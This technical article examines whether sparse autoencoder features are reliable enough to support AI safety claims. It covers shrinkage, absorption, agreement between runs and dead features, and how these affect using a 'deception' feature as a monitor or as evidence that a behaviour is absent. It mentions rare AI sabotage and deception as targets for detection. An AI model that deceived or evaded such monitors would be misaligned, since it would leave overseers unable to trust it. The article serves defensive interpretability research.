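# When a Sparse Autoencoder Is Trained Well Enough to Support Safety Claims

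## What a sparse autoencoder does and what safety claims ask of it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each internal state as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers look at the texts that activate an entry, give it a label such as "legal language" or "deception", and then treat it as a readout of that property inside the model. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. It is attractive for AI safety because a developer who could detect deception from a model's internal states would not have to rely on the model's answers. Whether a particular dictionary can support a safety claim depends on how it was trained and on what the claim is.

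### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The obvious way to read an activation is one coordinate, or neuron, at a time.

Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Anyone monitoring the model through that neuron alone could not tell citations from dialogue. In the image classifier Inception v1, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

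The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) worked out on small networks. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore give each concept (a human-meaningful property such as "this text is in French") its own direction, even when concepts far outnumber dimensions. The activation is then the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, a readout along one concept's direction also picks up a little of every other concept present. This interference is low when concepts are rare, because overlapping ones seldom occur together.

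Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five synthetic inputs of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the inputs were almost always nonzero, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each input was zero 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

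Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate how well one such opposed pair can be read. Two independent concepts, each present with probability p, share a single axis, one as +1 and the other as −1. A decoder that clips negative values to zero reads both correctly unless both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². For p = 0.01, that is once in 10,000 tokens, and the decoder captures about 99 percent of each concept's variance. A purely linear readout never captures more than half, however rare the concepts are. The readout therefore has to include a nonlinear step, as it does in an SAE.

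Superposition remains a hypothesis for real language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they can also arise without it. Rotating two perpendicular concept directions by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to both concepts, although the directions still don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues also describe a case without superposition in which one on-off neuron serves four mutually exclusive inputs, each with a different correct next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one input and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

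The assumption that a concept is a single direction also has exceptions. Shi and colleagues cite work in which days of the week and months lie on circles in two-dimensional planes. An SAE trained on such activations still returns a list of directions, and its output does not show the mismatch.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sparse sums of directions, one can try to run the sum backwards. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) puts the task this way: find a set of directions such that a sparse combination of them rebuilds each activation. Mathematicians know this as sparse dictionary learning. An SAE approaches it with two simple maps. For an activation x,

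encoder: f = σ(E(x − c) + b)

decoder: x̂ = Df + c

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The encoder matrix E, the bias vectors b and c, and the nonlinear function σ turn x into a long vector f of mostly zeros. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry of f by the matching column of D and adds up the results. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a sparsity term S. A feature (some papers say "latent") is one entry of f together with its column of D, whether or not the entry means anything.

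Finding the sparsest exact combination for a given activation is computationally intractable in general, and the SAE's encoder, a single matrix multiplication followed by σ, is a crude substitute. Bricken and colleagues chose such a simple encoder partly because it resembles the language model's own layers, whereas a stronger solver might extract information from the activations that the model cannot use.

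The common variants differ mainly in σ and S. The original recipe combines ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, with an L1 penalty, the sum of all the feature values. A penalty on the number of active features would be closer to the purpose, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Take one feature whose correct value is 5. The loss (5 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2, so the SAE systematically understates how strongly the feature is present. (The same trick would let an SAE lower its penalty for nothing, by halving f and doubling D, which is why trainers hold the columns of D at length one.)

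TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest encoder outputs on each token. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so a complicated token can use more than k features and a simple one fewer. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the batch comparison. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, below which its output is zero, and penalises the number of active features using an approximate gradient. Matryoshka SAEs change how the dictionary is arranged and usually use BatchTopK for sparsity. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors of nested portions of the dictionary, so the early features have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. This pushes the early features towards broad, common concepts.

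Whichever variant they use, the people who train an SAE make three main choices:

- The training budget is the number of activations they train on, with the compute this takes. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion.
- L0 is the average number of features active on a token. In TopK SAEs k sets it directly, commonly somewhere between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues, while in L1 and JumpReLU SAEs the trainer reaches it by adjusting λ.
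- Width is the number of features in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512 neurons, and later groups have gone to tens of millions on large models.

No theory gives the right width for an SAE, because nobody knows how many concepts a language model holds. In *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) assume that SAEs trained on language models always have fewer latents than the model has concepts.

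### Why a sparse reconstruction need not find the concepts

Suppose activations have just two coordinates and the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. The activation (3, 4) then has two exact decompositions:

(3, 4) = 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1)

(3, 4) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8)

Reconstruction error is zero either way. Using two features gives an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 7. Using the diagonal feature alone is sparser by both measures, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 penalty of 5. In a TopK SAE with k = 1, an encoder whose rows match the dictionary directions computes 3, 4 and 5 for the three features, and the SAE keeps only the diagonal's 5.

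Suppose the model represents two separate concepts, French text along (1, 0) and medical content along (0, 1). On a French medical text, the SAE activates a single "French medical text" feature and leaves its separate French and medical features inactive, although both concepts are present. The same output would be correct if the model instead represented a single concept along the diagonal. The loss cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on the activations, which are identical in both.

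The ratio does not have to be exactly three to four. The activation (4, 3) equals 3.75 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.75 × (1, 0), which has an L1 penalty of 5.5, compared with 7 when the two concepts are represented separately. The medicine feature is again inactive on a medical text. This is a small case of feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. A diagonal feature takes up a place in the dictionary, so it lowers the average loss only if French and medicine occur together often enough to outweigh the benefit of using that place for another feature.

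Identifiability is the question of whether training would recover the true dictionary if one did generate the activations. Classical results show that it would when the dictionary's directions overlap little. In the example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and Barez and colleagues think high overlap is probably unavoidable in language models. Shi and colleagues review guarantees for particular SAE variants under particular assumptions about the data, along with an analysis in which the best possible SAE recovers the true directions only under stringent sparsity conditions. The standard scores, such as explained variance (how much of the activations the SAE rebuilds) and loss recovered (how well the language model still predicts text from the rebuilt version), therefore can't establish that a trained dictionary is the true one, though these results don't show that trained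 dictionaries are usually wrong. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate features by hand because an SAE can do well on sparsity and loss recovered without helping anyone interpret the model.

### Four uses of a feature in safety work

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what people do with the feature. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the weak claim that an activation carries some information about a property to the strong claim that an account of the mechanism predicts behaviour in new situations. For safety work, it is enough to divide claims into four uses, listed roughly from least to most demanding: exploration, detection, assurance of absence and intervention.

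In exploration, a feature only has to suggest a hypothesis. Suppose an auditor notices that a feature labelled "flattery" is active when a model comments on users' business plans. The auditor then writes fresh prompts and checks whether the model flatters. The French medical feature would do no harm here. A misleading label would mostly waste time, provided that somebody runs the check. Exploration also misses things, but it isn't meant to produce a complete list.

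A monitor that uses a feature for detection reports the behaviour whenever the feature fires, without a separate check. False alarms then become the main problem, and the rarer the behaviour, the larger their share of all alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and a feature fires on 90 percent of the deceptive conversations and 1 percent of the honest ones. In a million conversations it flags 90 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Even a feature that tracks its concept perfectly may raise false alarms about behaviour. A "deception" feature, for example, can fire because the user has asked for a story about a con man.

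In assurance of absence, the inference runs the other way, from a silent feature to an absent behaviour. Safety researchers badly want this assurance because behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but, as Barez and colleagues point out, cannot verify that it lacks one. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete enumeration of a model's features would let people say that the model will never deliberately deceive. Misses are the damaging error here, because a single miss makes the assurance false, while a false alarm only leads to a review. The inference holds only if the dictionary contains the concept, the feature fires on every instance of it, including instances unlike the training text, and the model has no other way of representing it. The medicine feature in the example fails on a plainly medical text.

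For intervention to work, changing the feature must change the behaviour and little else. Researchers either set the feature to zero (ablation) or add its direction to the activations (steering). In the example, ablating the medicine feature on (3, 4) does nothing, because the feature is already at zero. Ablating the diagonal feature removes both the medical content and the French. Barez and colleagues propose three tests: whether ablating the feature removes the concept from the model's responses (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the behaviour (sufficiency), and whether the effect matches the concept and nothing more (specificity). Side effects are probably more dangerous than an edit that does nothing, because testing the target behaviour exposes an ineffective edit, while side effects may appear in a behaviour that nobody thought to test.

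The four are ordered, but success at one does not guarantee success at those below it. A steering direction can change behaviour reliably and still be a poor detector. A feature can also detect a concept well but have no effect when ablated, because the model also carries the same information along other directions.

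## Training budget and whether a second run finds the same features

An SAE cannot learn a concept that hardly appears in its training data. If a concept occurs on average once in 10 million tokens, a run on 500 million tokens will include it about 50 times, while a run on 5 million tokens has roughly a 60 percent chance of never including it. Sabotage or deliberate deception by an AI system is probably rare in ordinary web text, so the training budget may be the first thing that limits whether an SAE learns some of the concepts that matter most to safety.

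The budget also matters for common concepts, because a feature's direction keeps moving during training. One way to check whether it has settled is to train a second SAE and look for the same feature in it. Researchers have compared runs on different amounts of data, and runs that differ only in their random starting weights. In both cases the features match much less than you would expect from the reconstruction scores.

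### Scaling laws for reconstruction error

The first systematic work on SAE budgets studied reconstruction error. A scaling law is a curve, usually a power law, that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that the lowest error an SAE can reach follows a power law in training compute, although the smallest SAEs fall off the trend. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that error also follows a power law in width and k, as long as k is small compared with the model's dimension, and that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error. Anthropic also used scaling laws to choose settings for SAEs with up to 34 million features on its production model Claude 3 Sonnet.

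Error falls slowly as compute increases. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted curves of error against compute for SAEs trained on text embeddings (vectors that each summarise a whole text). Error fell in proportion to compute raised to a power between −0.11 and −0.16, so ten times the compute removes between 22 and 31 percent of the error. Doubling the SAE's width removes 8 to 12 percent.

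Gao and colleagues themselves called this way of choosing a budget arguably unprincipled. A wider dictionary loosens the SAE's bottleneck, which makes a lower reconstruction error easier to reach, but people use SAEs for their features rather than their reconstructions. A developer can use a scaling law to estimate when more compute no longer reduces error enough to be worthwhile, but not to determine whether a second run would find the same features.

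### From 5 million to 500 million tokens

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both the effect of training budget and whether a second run finds the same features. They trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on three open language models, Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They ran web text through each model and trained the SAEs on 1, 5, 10 or 100 percent of the resulting activations, which correspond to 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. They then compared the other SAEs with the 500-million-token SAE.

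Reconstruction came close to the reference early. For a Gemma BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 features and k = 80, loss recovered was 0.979 at 5 million tokens, 0.985 at both 25 and 50 million, and 0.987 at 500 million. (Seen from the other end, the unrecovered part fell from 2.1 to 1.3 percent, which is a larger change than the first set of numbers suggests.)

Most other scores on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks, showed no clear trend. In the same SAE, the accuracy of the best single feature as a classifier for a given concept went from 0.732 to 0.787, then to 0.729 and 0.765. The score for automatically written feature descriptions peaked at 50 million tokens. Each of these numbers comes from one training run, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

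Absorption is an exception. Across twelve ReLU configurations on Gemma, the SAEs trained on 500 million tokens showed more absorption than those from shorter runs. The gap was largest against the 5-million-token runs (0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1) and smallest against the 50-million-token runs (0.030), and all the differences were statistically significant. The four BatchTopK configurations also showed more absorption on average with longer training, but the difference was not significant. The ReLU result fits the French medical example. A diagonal feature lowers the loss, and longer training gives the SAE more chance to learn it. If that is the reason, more training makes absorption worse.

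Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations they kept. As an alternative to random sampling, they tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. This favoured activations with large norms, which may not be the ones that represent rare concepts. At the 5-million-token budget on Gemma, the average norm of the selected activations was 29 percent higher than in the full stream. The resulting features had better automatic descriptions in 79 percent of matched comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. These SAEs also tended to use fewer features per token (51 instead of 80 on Gemma at the same budget), which may partly explain the better descriptions, because sparser SAEs often have features that are easier to describe.

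### How to decide that two features are the same

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 12 in another. To match them, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every feature in one dictionary and every feature in the other, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

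The pairing with the highest total cosine similarity may not include the most similar pair. Suppose A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

Ghosh and colleagues did this twice, once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as strictly matched if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. They called it counterpart agreement if the partner was the same, regardless of the cosine similarities.

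| Model and SAE | Strictly matched, 5M tokens | 25M | 50M | Counterpart agreement, 5M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% | 66.6% | 83.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% | 66.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% | 69.9% | 82.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 47.2% | 69.4% |
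| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% | 73.9% | 79.9% |

Counterpart agreement is a much weaker finding. The algorithm has to give every feature a partner, even a poor one, so the two pairings can agree on a partner that points in a quite different direction. In the Gemma BatchTopK SAE at 5 million tokens, matched decoder directions had an average cosine of only 0.454. In Gemma ReLU, the two pairings agreed on a pair of features with an average cosine below 0.2. One feature was for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and the other was for LaTeX code and mathematical formatting. An auditor who copied the label from one dictionary to the other would have mislabelled the feature.

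The 0.7 cosine threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's activations, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. But it is a fairly loose test of whether two features are the same, because directions 45 degrees apart still pass. The medicine and French medical directions, which have a cosine of 0.8, would count as the same feature.

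### What the data experiment leaves open

Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps the same across training budgets and used each activation once. Their appendix gives a batch size of 2,048. These three statements can't all be true, because at that batch size 500 million activations give about 244,000 steps and 5 million give about 2,440. To run for 244,000 steps, the 5-million-activation run would have to use each activation about 100 times or reduce its batch size to about 20 activations.

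The small runs probably took more than 2,440 steps, or the sparsity penalty's warm-up was shorter than the 5,000 steps listed in the appendix. Otherwise, the runs would also have ended before the penalty reached full strength, which should have left the SAEs much less sparse. Among the narrower ReLU SAEs on Gemma, the one with the heaviest penalty had an L0 of 83 at 5 million tokens and 84 at 500 million, while an SAE with half that penalty had an L0 of 271 at the full budget.

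The meaning of the 2.2 percent depends on whether the small runs took as many steps as the large ones. If they took fewer, their features may not have had time to converge, and more passes over the same 5 million activations might have helped. If the step counts really were equal, the small runs needed more data. Someone who trains an SAE on 5 million tokens in the usual way gets both few steps and little data, so the practical warning applies either way.

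The experiment also has only one 500-million-token run per configuration, so it is unknown how many of that run's features a second run of the same length would recover. That share is the practical ceiling for shorter runs. If it were 30 percent, the 50-million-token Gemma SAE would already be about as good as it could get by this measure.

The closest proxy for the ceiling comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), who trained TopK SAEs of width 16,384 on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that 56 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, which is well above 28.9 percent and suggests room for improvement. But they used a different sparsity rule and compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass, so the ceiling for the strict criterion may be a good deal lower.

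The two runs also may not have been independent. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). This would be very unlikely by chance in independent dictionaries with tens of thousands of features. Both SAEs probably started from the same random weights, and features kept their original positions during training. Pair 2782 is the one that joins "average" to LaTeX code, so its match may reflect little more than the shared starting weights.

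Starting both runs from the same weights would inflate the strict figures too. Features that never activated in either run might have kept their initial weights and matched perfectly, which could account for part of the high ReLU figures at 5 million tokens. Agreement between independent runs is probably lower than the figures in the table.

### Runs that differ only in the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed, the number that sets an SAE's random starting weights. By the strict criterion described above, which Ghosh and colleagues took from this work, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. For an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent.

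Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35 percent of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. Longer training raised the overlap between runs, while a wider dictionary or a larger k lowered it.

Some unshared features are interpretable. In one run, Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to single characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect the first feature existed.

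Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Agreement between two of these SAEs is therefore weaker evidence that a new run would find the same features than agreement between SAEs with different seeds would be.

They conclude that an SAE is one useful way to divide up the activations, and that researchers should not treat its features as a complete list of what the model uses.

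### Consistency as a requirement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that the random seed affects which features an SAE learns, but think the pessimism goes too far. They want researchers to report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. They measure agreement by the average absolute cosine similarity of matched decoder directions. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on Pythia-160M activations, reached about 0.80 after 500 million tokens, and for some types of SAE the average was still rising late in training.

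That result conflicts less with the 42 percent than it seems to, because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches and leaves out the encoder. Song and colleagues also selected the settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of SAE, so a typical SAE may do worse.

Rare features also match less well than the average suggests. Those that fired between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens, only 127 of about 16,000, had a mean cosine of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. The concept from the start of this section, seen 50 times in 500 million tokens, is at the lower end of that range. A named feature for an unusual behaviour may well belong to this rare group, and the dictionary's overall score would then be a poor guide to how well that feature matches.

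Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem from sparse dictionary learning. The theorem requires that no activation have two different decompositions into k or fewer features. The dictionary in the French medical example fails this condition at k = 2. If the condition holds and reconstruction is perfect, a suitable set of activations determines the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features. The theorem guarantees that such a set exists, with a size of k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. For a width of 16,384 and k = 64, that is more than 10³⁶⁰ activations. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives little reason to expect two runs to agree at any practical training budget.

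Two training runs can both recover the true features well and still disagree with each other. Song and colleagues showed this with synthetic activations built from 80 known directions (the true features), on which they trained SAEs with 160 features. The true features had an average cosine of 0.95 with their learned matches, but the average between two runs was only 0.77. When an SAE has more features than it needs, it can represent the same true feature in several acceptable ways, and these can differ between runs. A feature that closely matches a true one can therefore be missing from a second run.

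Studies disagree about which type of SAE is most reproducible. Song and colleagues found TopK clearly more reproducible than ReLU. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2. In the GPT-2 study, 81 percent of ReLU features and 52 percent of TopK features recurred in nearly every run at similar sparsity, though the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89). Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many features that almost never fired, and these lowered the average agreement between runs. This may explain much of the conflict between the studies, and it is a reason to measure agreement for each SAE instead of relying on its type.

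### Unstable features in a shared subspace

To learn what the unshared features are, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small older model, each on a billion tokens with a different seed. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the runs. About half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

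Lack of exposure cannot fully explain why some features are unstable. The unstable features fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, which is 1.8 million times in a run of a billion tokens. With more training, their share fell at first and then levelled off near 8 percent at 10 billion tokens.

Most unstable features look unimportant to the model's ordinary work. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of stable and unstable features, making the unstable groups four times as large because their features fire less often. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Many of them respond to fragments of spelling, and the word "substring" occurs in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features. However, an average over ordinary text is weak evidence that unstable features are unimportant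 for safety, because a feature that matters only during rare misbehaviour would hardly affect it.

Their main finding is that the individual unstable directions differ between runs but together occupy much the same subspace. For example, suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Each set consists of three perpendicular unit vectors, and both sets span the same space. But every cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is either 2/3 or −1/3, so no feature passes the 0.7 threshold, and by that measure the two runs have nothing in common.

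Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 true features in one plane and let 80 others point anywhere. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features but, as the researchers say, does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

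The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also large. By a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions effectively uses, the unstable features take up 59 to 65 percent of the 768 available, and the stable ones about 80 percent. Knowing that a concept lies somewhere in several hundred dimensions is far from enough to detect it.

The share of unstable features varies widely between SAEs. It was between 0.5 and 4.2 percent in the Gemma-2-2B SAEs but 47 percent in one wide SAE on Pythia-160M, so a figure from one model and layer can't be assumed to hold for another.

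Two methods for making features more consistent across runs look promising. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE built from them. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The portion of live features strictly shared across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

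The penalty also left about 90 percent of the dictionary dead, with 1,699 live features out of 16,384 at k = 40. The runs shared about 600 features, up from at most about 330. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the gain comes from the smaller dictionary. Either repair could discard a rare feature that a safety team needs, because both favour features that most runs find easily.

### What follows for a claim about one named feature

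Suppose a developer reports that feature 9,214 of its SAE is the model's deception feature. If Paulo and Belrose are right, the label describes a part of that SAE, and the developer overstates the result by calling it the model's feature. The developer can still use the feature as a detector if it performs well when tested on fresh, labelled examples of deception. That result holds whether or not another seed would have found the same feature. The developer would have to repeat the test after retraining the SAE, because feature 9,214 may then be something else and the new SAE may have no feature matching the old one.

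Song and colleagues would ask the developer to train more SAEs before making a scientific claim about the model. One extra run is weak evidence, whether or not it contains the feature. In the GPT-2 experiment, about a quarter of features were missing from a typical second run, and the unstable tenth of features accounts for less than half of those misses. Most of the rest come from features that recur in some runs and not in others. Even if five further runs all contained the feature, its true rate of reappearance could be as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

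If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, a feature that fails to reappear may still reflect something real, but the developer has described a single feature when the claim should be about a subspace. In the three-dimensional example, a concept along (1, 0, 0) has a cosine of 2/3 with two features of the second run, and each of those also responds to one of the other two original directions. A monitor built on either feature would therefore get a weaker signal for the concept, mixed with signal from another direction. It would be better to use several features together or fit a classifier directly to the activations.

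All three readings weaken claims that a feature is absent more than any other kind of claim. If one run contains a well-described feature that the next one lacks, then each dictionary is missing something that the SAE could have found. When no deception feature is active, the run may just have failed to learn it. Combining several runs would reduce this risk, but Paulo and Belrose's curve gives no sign that new features run out after nine runs.

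A second run can reveal features that depend on chance, but not errors that the training objective favors in every run. For example, a French medical feature may appear with every seed because it lowers the loss, and the medicine feature may then fail to activate on French medical texts each time.

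## Dead features: why they arise and what their number shows

A dead feature is one that never activates on a large sample of inputs. It contributes nothing to any reconstruction, and a monitor built on it would never raise an alarm. An SAE's width is therefore only an upper limit on the number of features it uses. In some published SAEs, most features are dead.

### Why a silent feature stays silent

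Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how much a small change in it would alter the loss. Suppose a feature's pre-activation, which is its encoder output before the ReLU, is −0.3 on some token. Raising it to −0.29 makes no difference, because the ReLU turns both into zero. The feature's encoder weights and bias therefore get a gradient of zero on that token, and so does its decoder column, which the decoder multiplies by zero. In a TopK SAE, the same happens to a feature whose pre-activation is positive but not among the k largest. If this happens on every training token, the loss never changes the feature's own parameters. The feature can become active again only if something else changes, such as the bias that all features share or the weights of the features it competes with.

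Some features are dead before training starts, and others die during it. An L1 penalty drives a feature to zero if it contributes too little to reconstruction. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained ReLU SAEs on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. The SAEs started with no dead features, but about 80 percent died under the strongest of four L1 penalties. A high learning rate can also kill features, because a single large update can push a feature below zero on every input.

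A feature that fires after a long silence may soon go silent again. The usual optimiser, Adam, bases each update partly on a running record of past gradients. After a long silence this record is out of date, and the resulting update can be large enough to silence the feature again. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their series of online research articles, also suspected that features which fire extremely rarely never found a useful decoder direction, so training pushes their activations down whenever they fire.

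### How the count depends on the sample

No finite sample can prove that a feature never fires. Suppose the SAE has a perfect feature for the previous section's concept, which occurs once in 10 million tokens. On a sample of 10 million tokens, a common choice for large dictionaries, the feature has a 37 percent chance of never firing and being counted as dead. On the 100,000 held-out examples that Simon and colleagues used, the chance is 99 percent. Barez and colleagues also count features that fire extremely rarely as dead, with 0.01 percent of inputs as an example cut-off. The feature would have to fire a thousand times as often to count as alive by that standard.

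Simon and colleagues chose 100,000 examples because the share of dead features levelled off at about that sample size in the models they checked. But the share can level off while the sample still misses a few very rare features, and these may be the ones a safety team is looking for.

The cut-off can also affect what the SAE learns, because several remedies modify any feature that has been silent for longer than the cut-off. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues applied their remedy after 10 million silent tokens. They note that this makes one activation per 10 million tokens, in a sense, the lowest firing rate a feature can have. A correct feature for something rarer would repeatedly be treated as dead, and the remedy would pull it towards whatever the SAE was reconstructing badly at the time.

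### Dead shares in the first large dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2 percent, 35 percent and 65 percent of their features were dead, respectively. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million live features, only about four times as many as the 4-million-feature SAE, although it was eight times as wide.

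They used a training recipe that Anthropic had described a month earlier in its Transformer Circuits Thread. In that earlier work, fewer than 1 percent of features were dead at the end of training, and the team no longer used its older methods for reviving them. A recipe that leaves few dead features in one SAE can evidently leave many in a larger one.

When Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 2 million features on GPT-2 without any remedy for dead features, up to 90 percent of the features were dead. With two remedies, only 7 percent were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4. That SAE had about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic's SAE with 34 million total features. Both results date from 2024 and reflect the training methods of the time more than what is possible now.

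### How an offset in the activations kills features

Simon and colleagues set out to explain why the same SAE settings gave almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72 percent on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. In ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from 20 to 80 percent depending on the layer.

The cause was visible before training. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with an encoder weight of +0.01 on that coordinate gets +10 from it and fires on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. Only features whose weight on that coordinate is very close to zero respond to what the input contains.

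More generally, let μ be the average activation and w a feature's encoder direction. With all biases at zero, as at the start of training, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is a constant offset, and the second is a signal that varies with the input. Simon and colleagues measure how severe the offset is by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ is the vector of each coordinate's standard deviation.

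The share of dead features at initialization follows in three steps:

1. The encoder directions are random unit vectors in d dimensions. Across features, the shift is therefore roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. For a single feature, the signal is roughly normal across inputs with standard deviation ‖σ‖/√d.
2. Among N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For N = 100,000, C is about 4.26.
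3. A feature never gets above zero if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels d and leaves

P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

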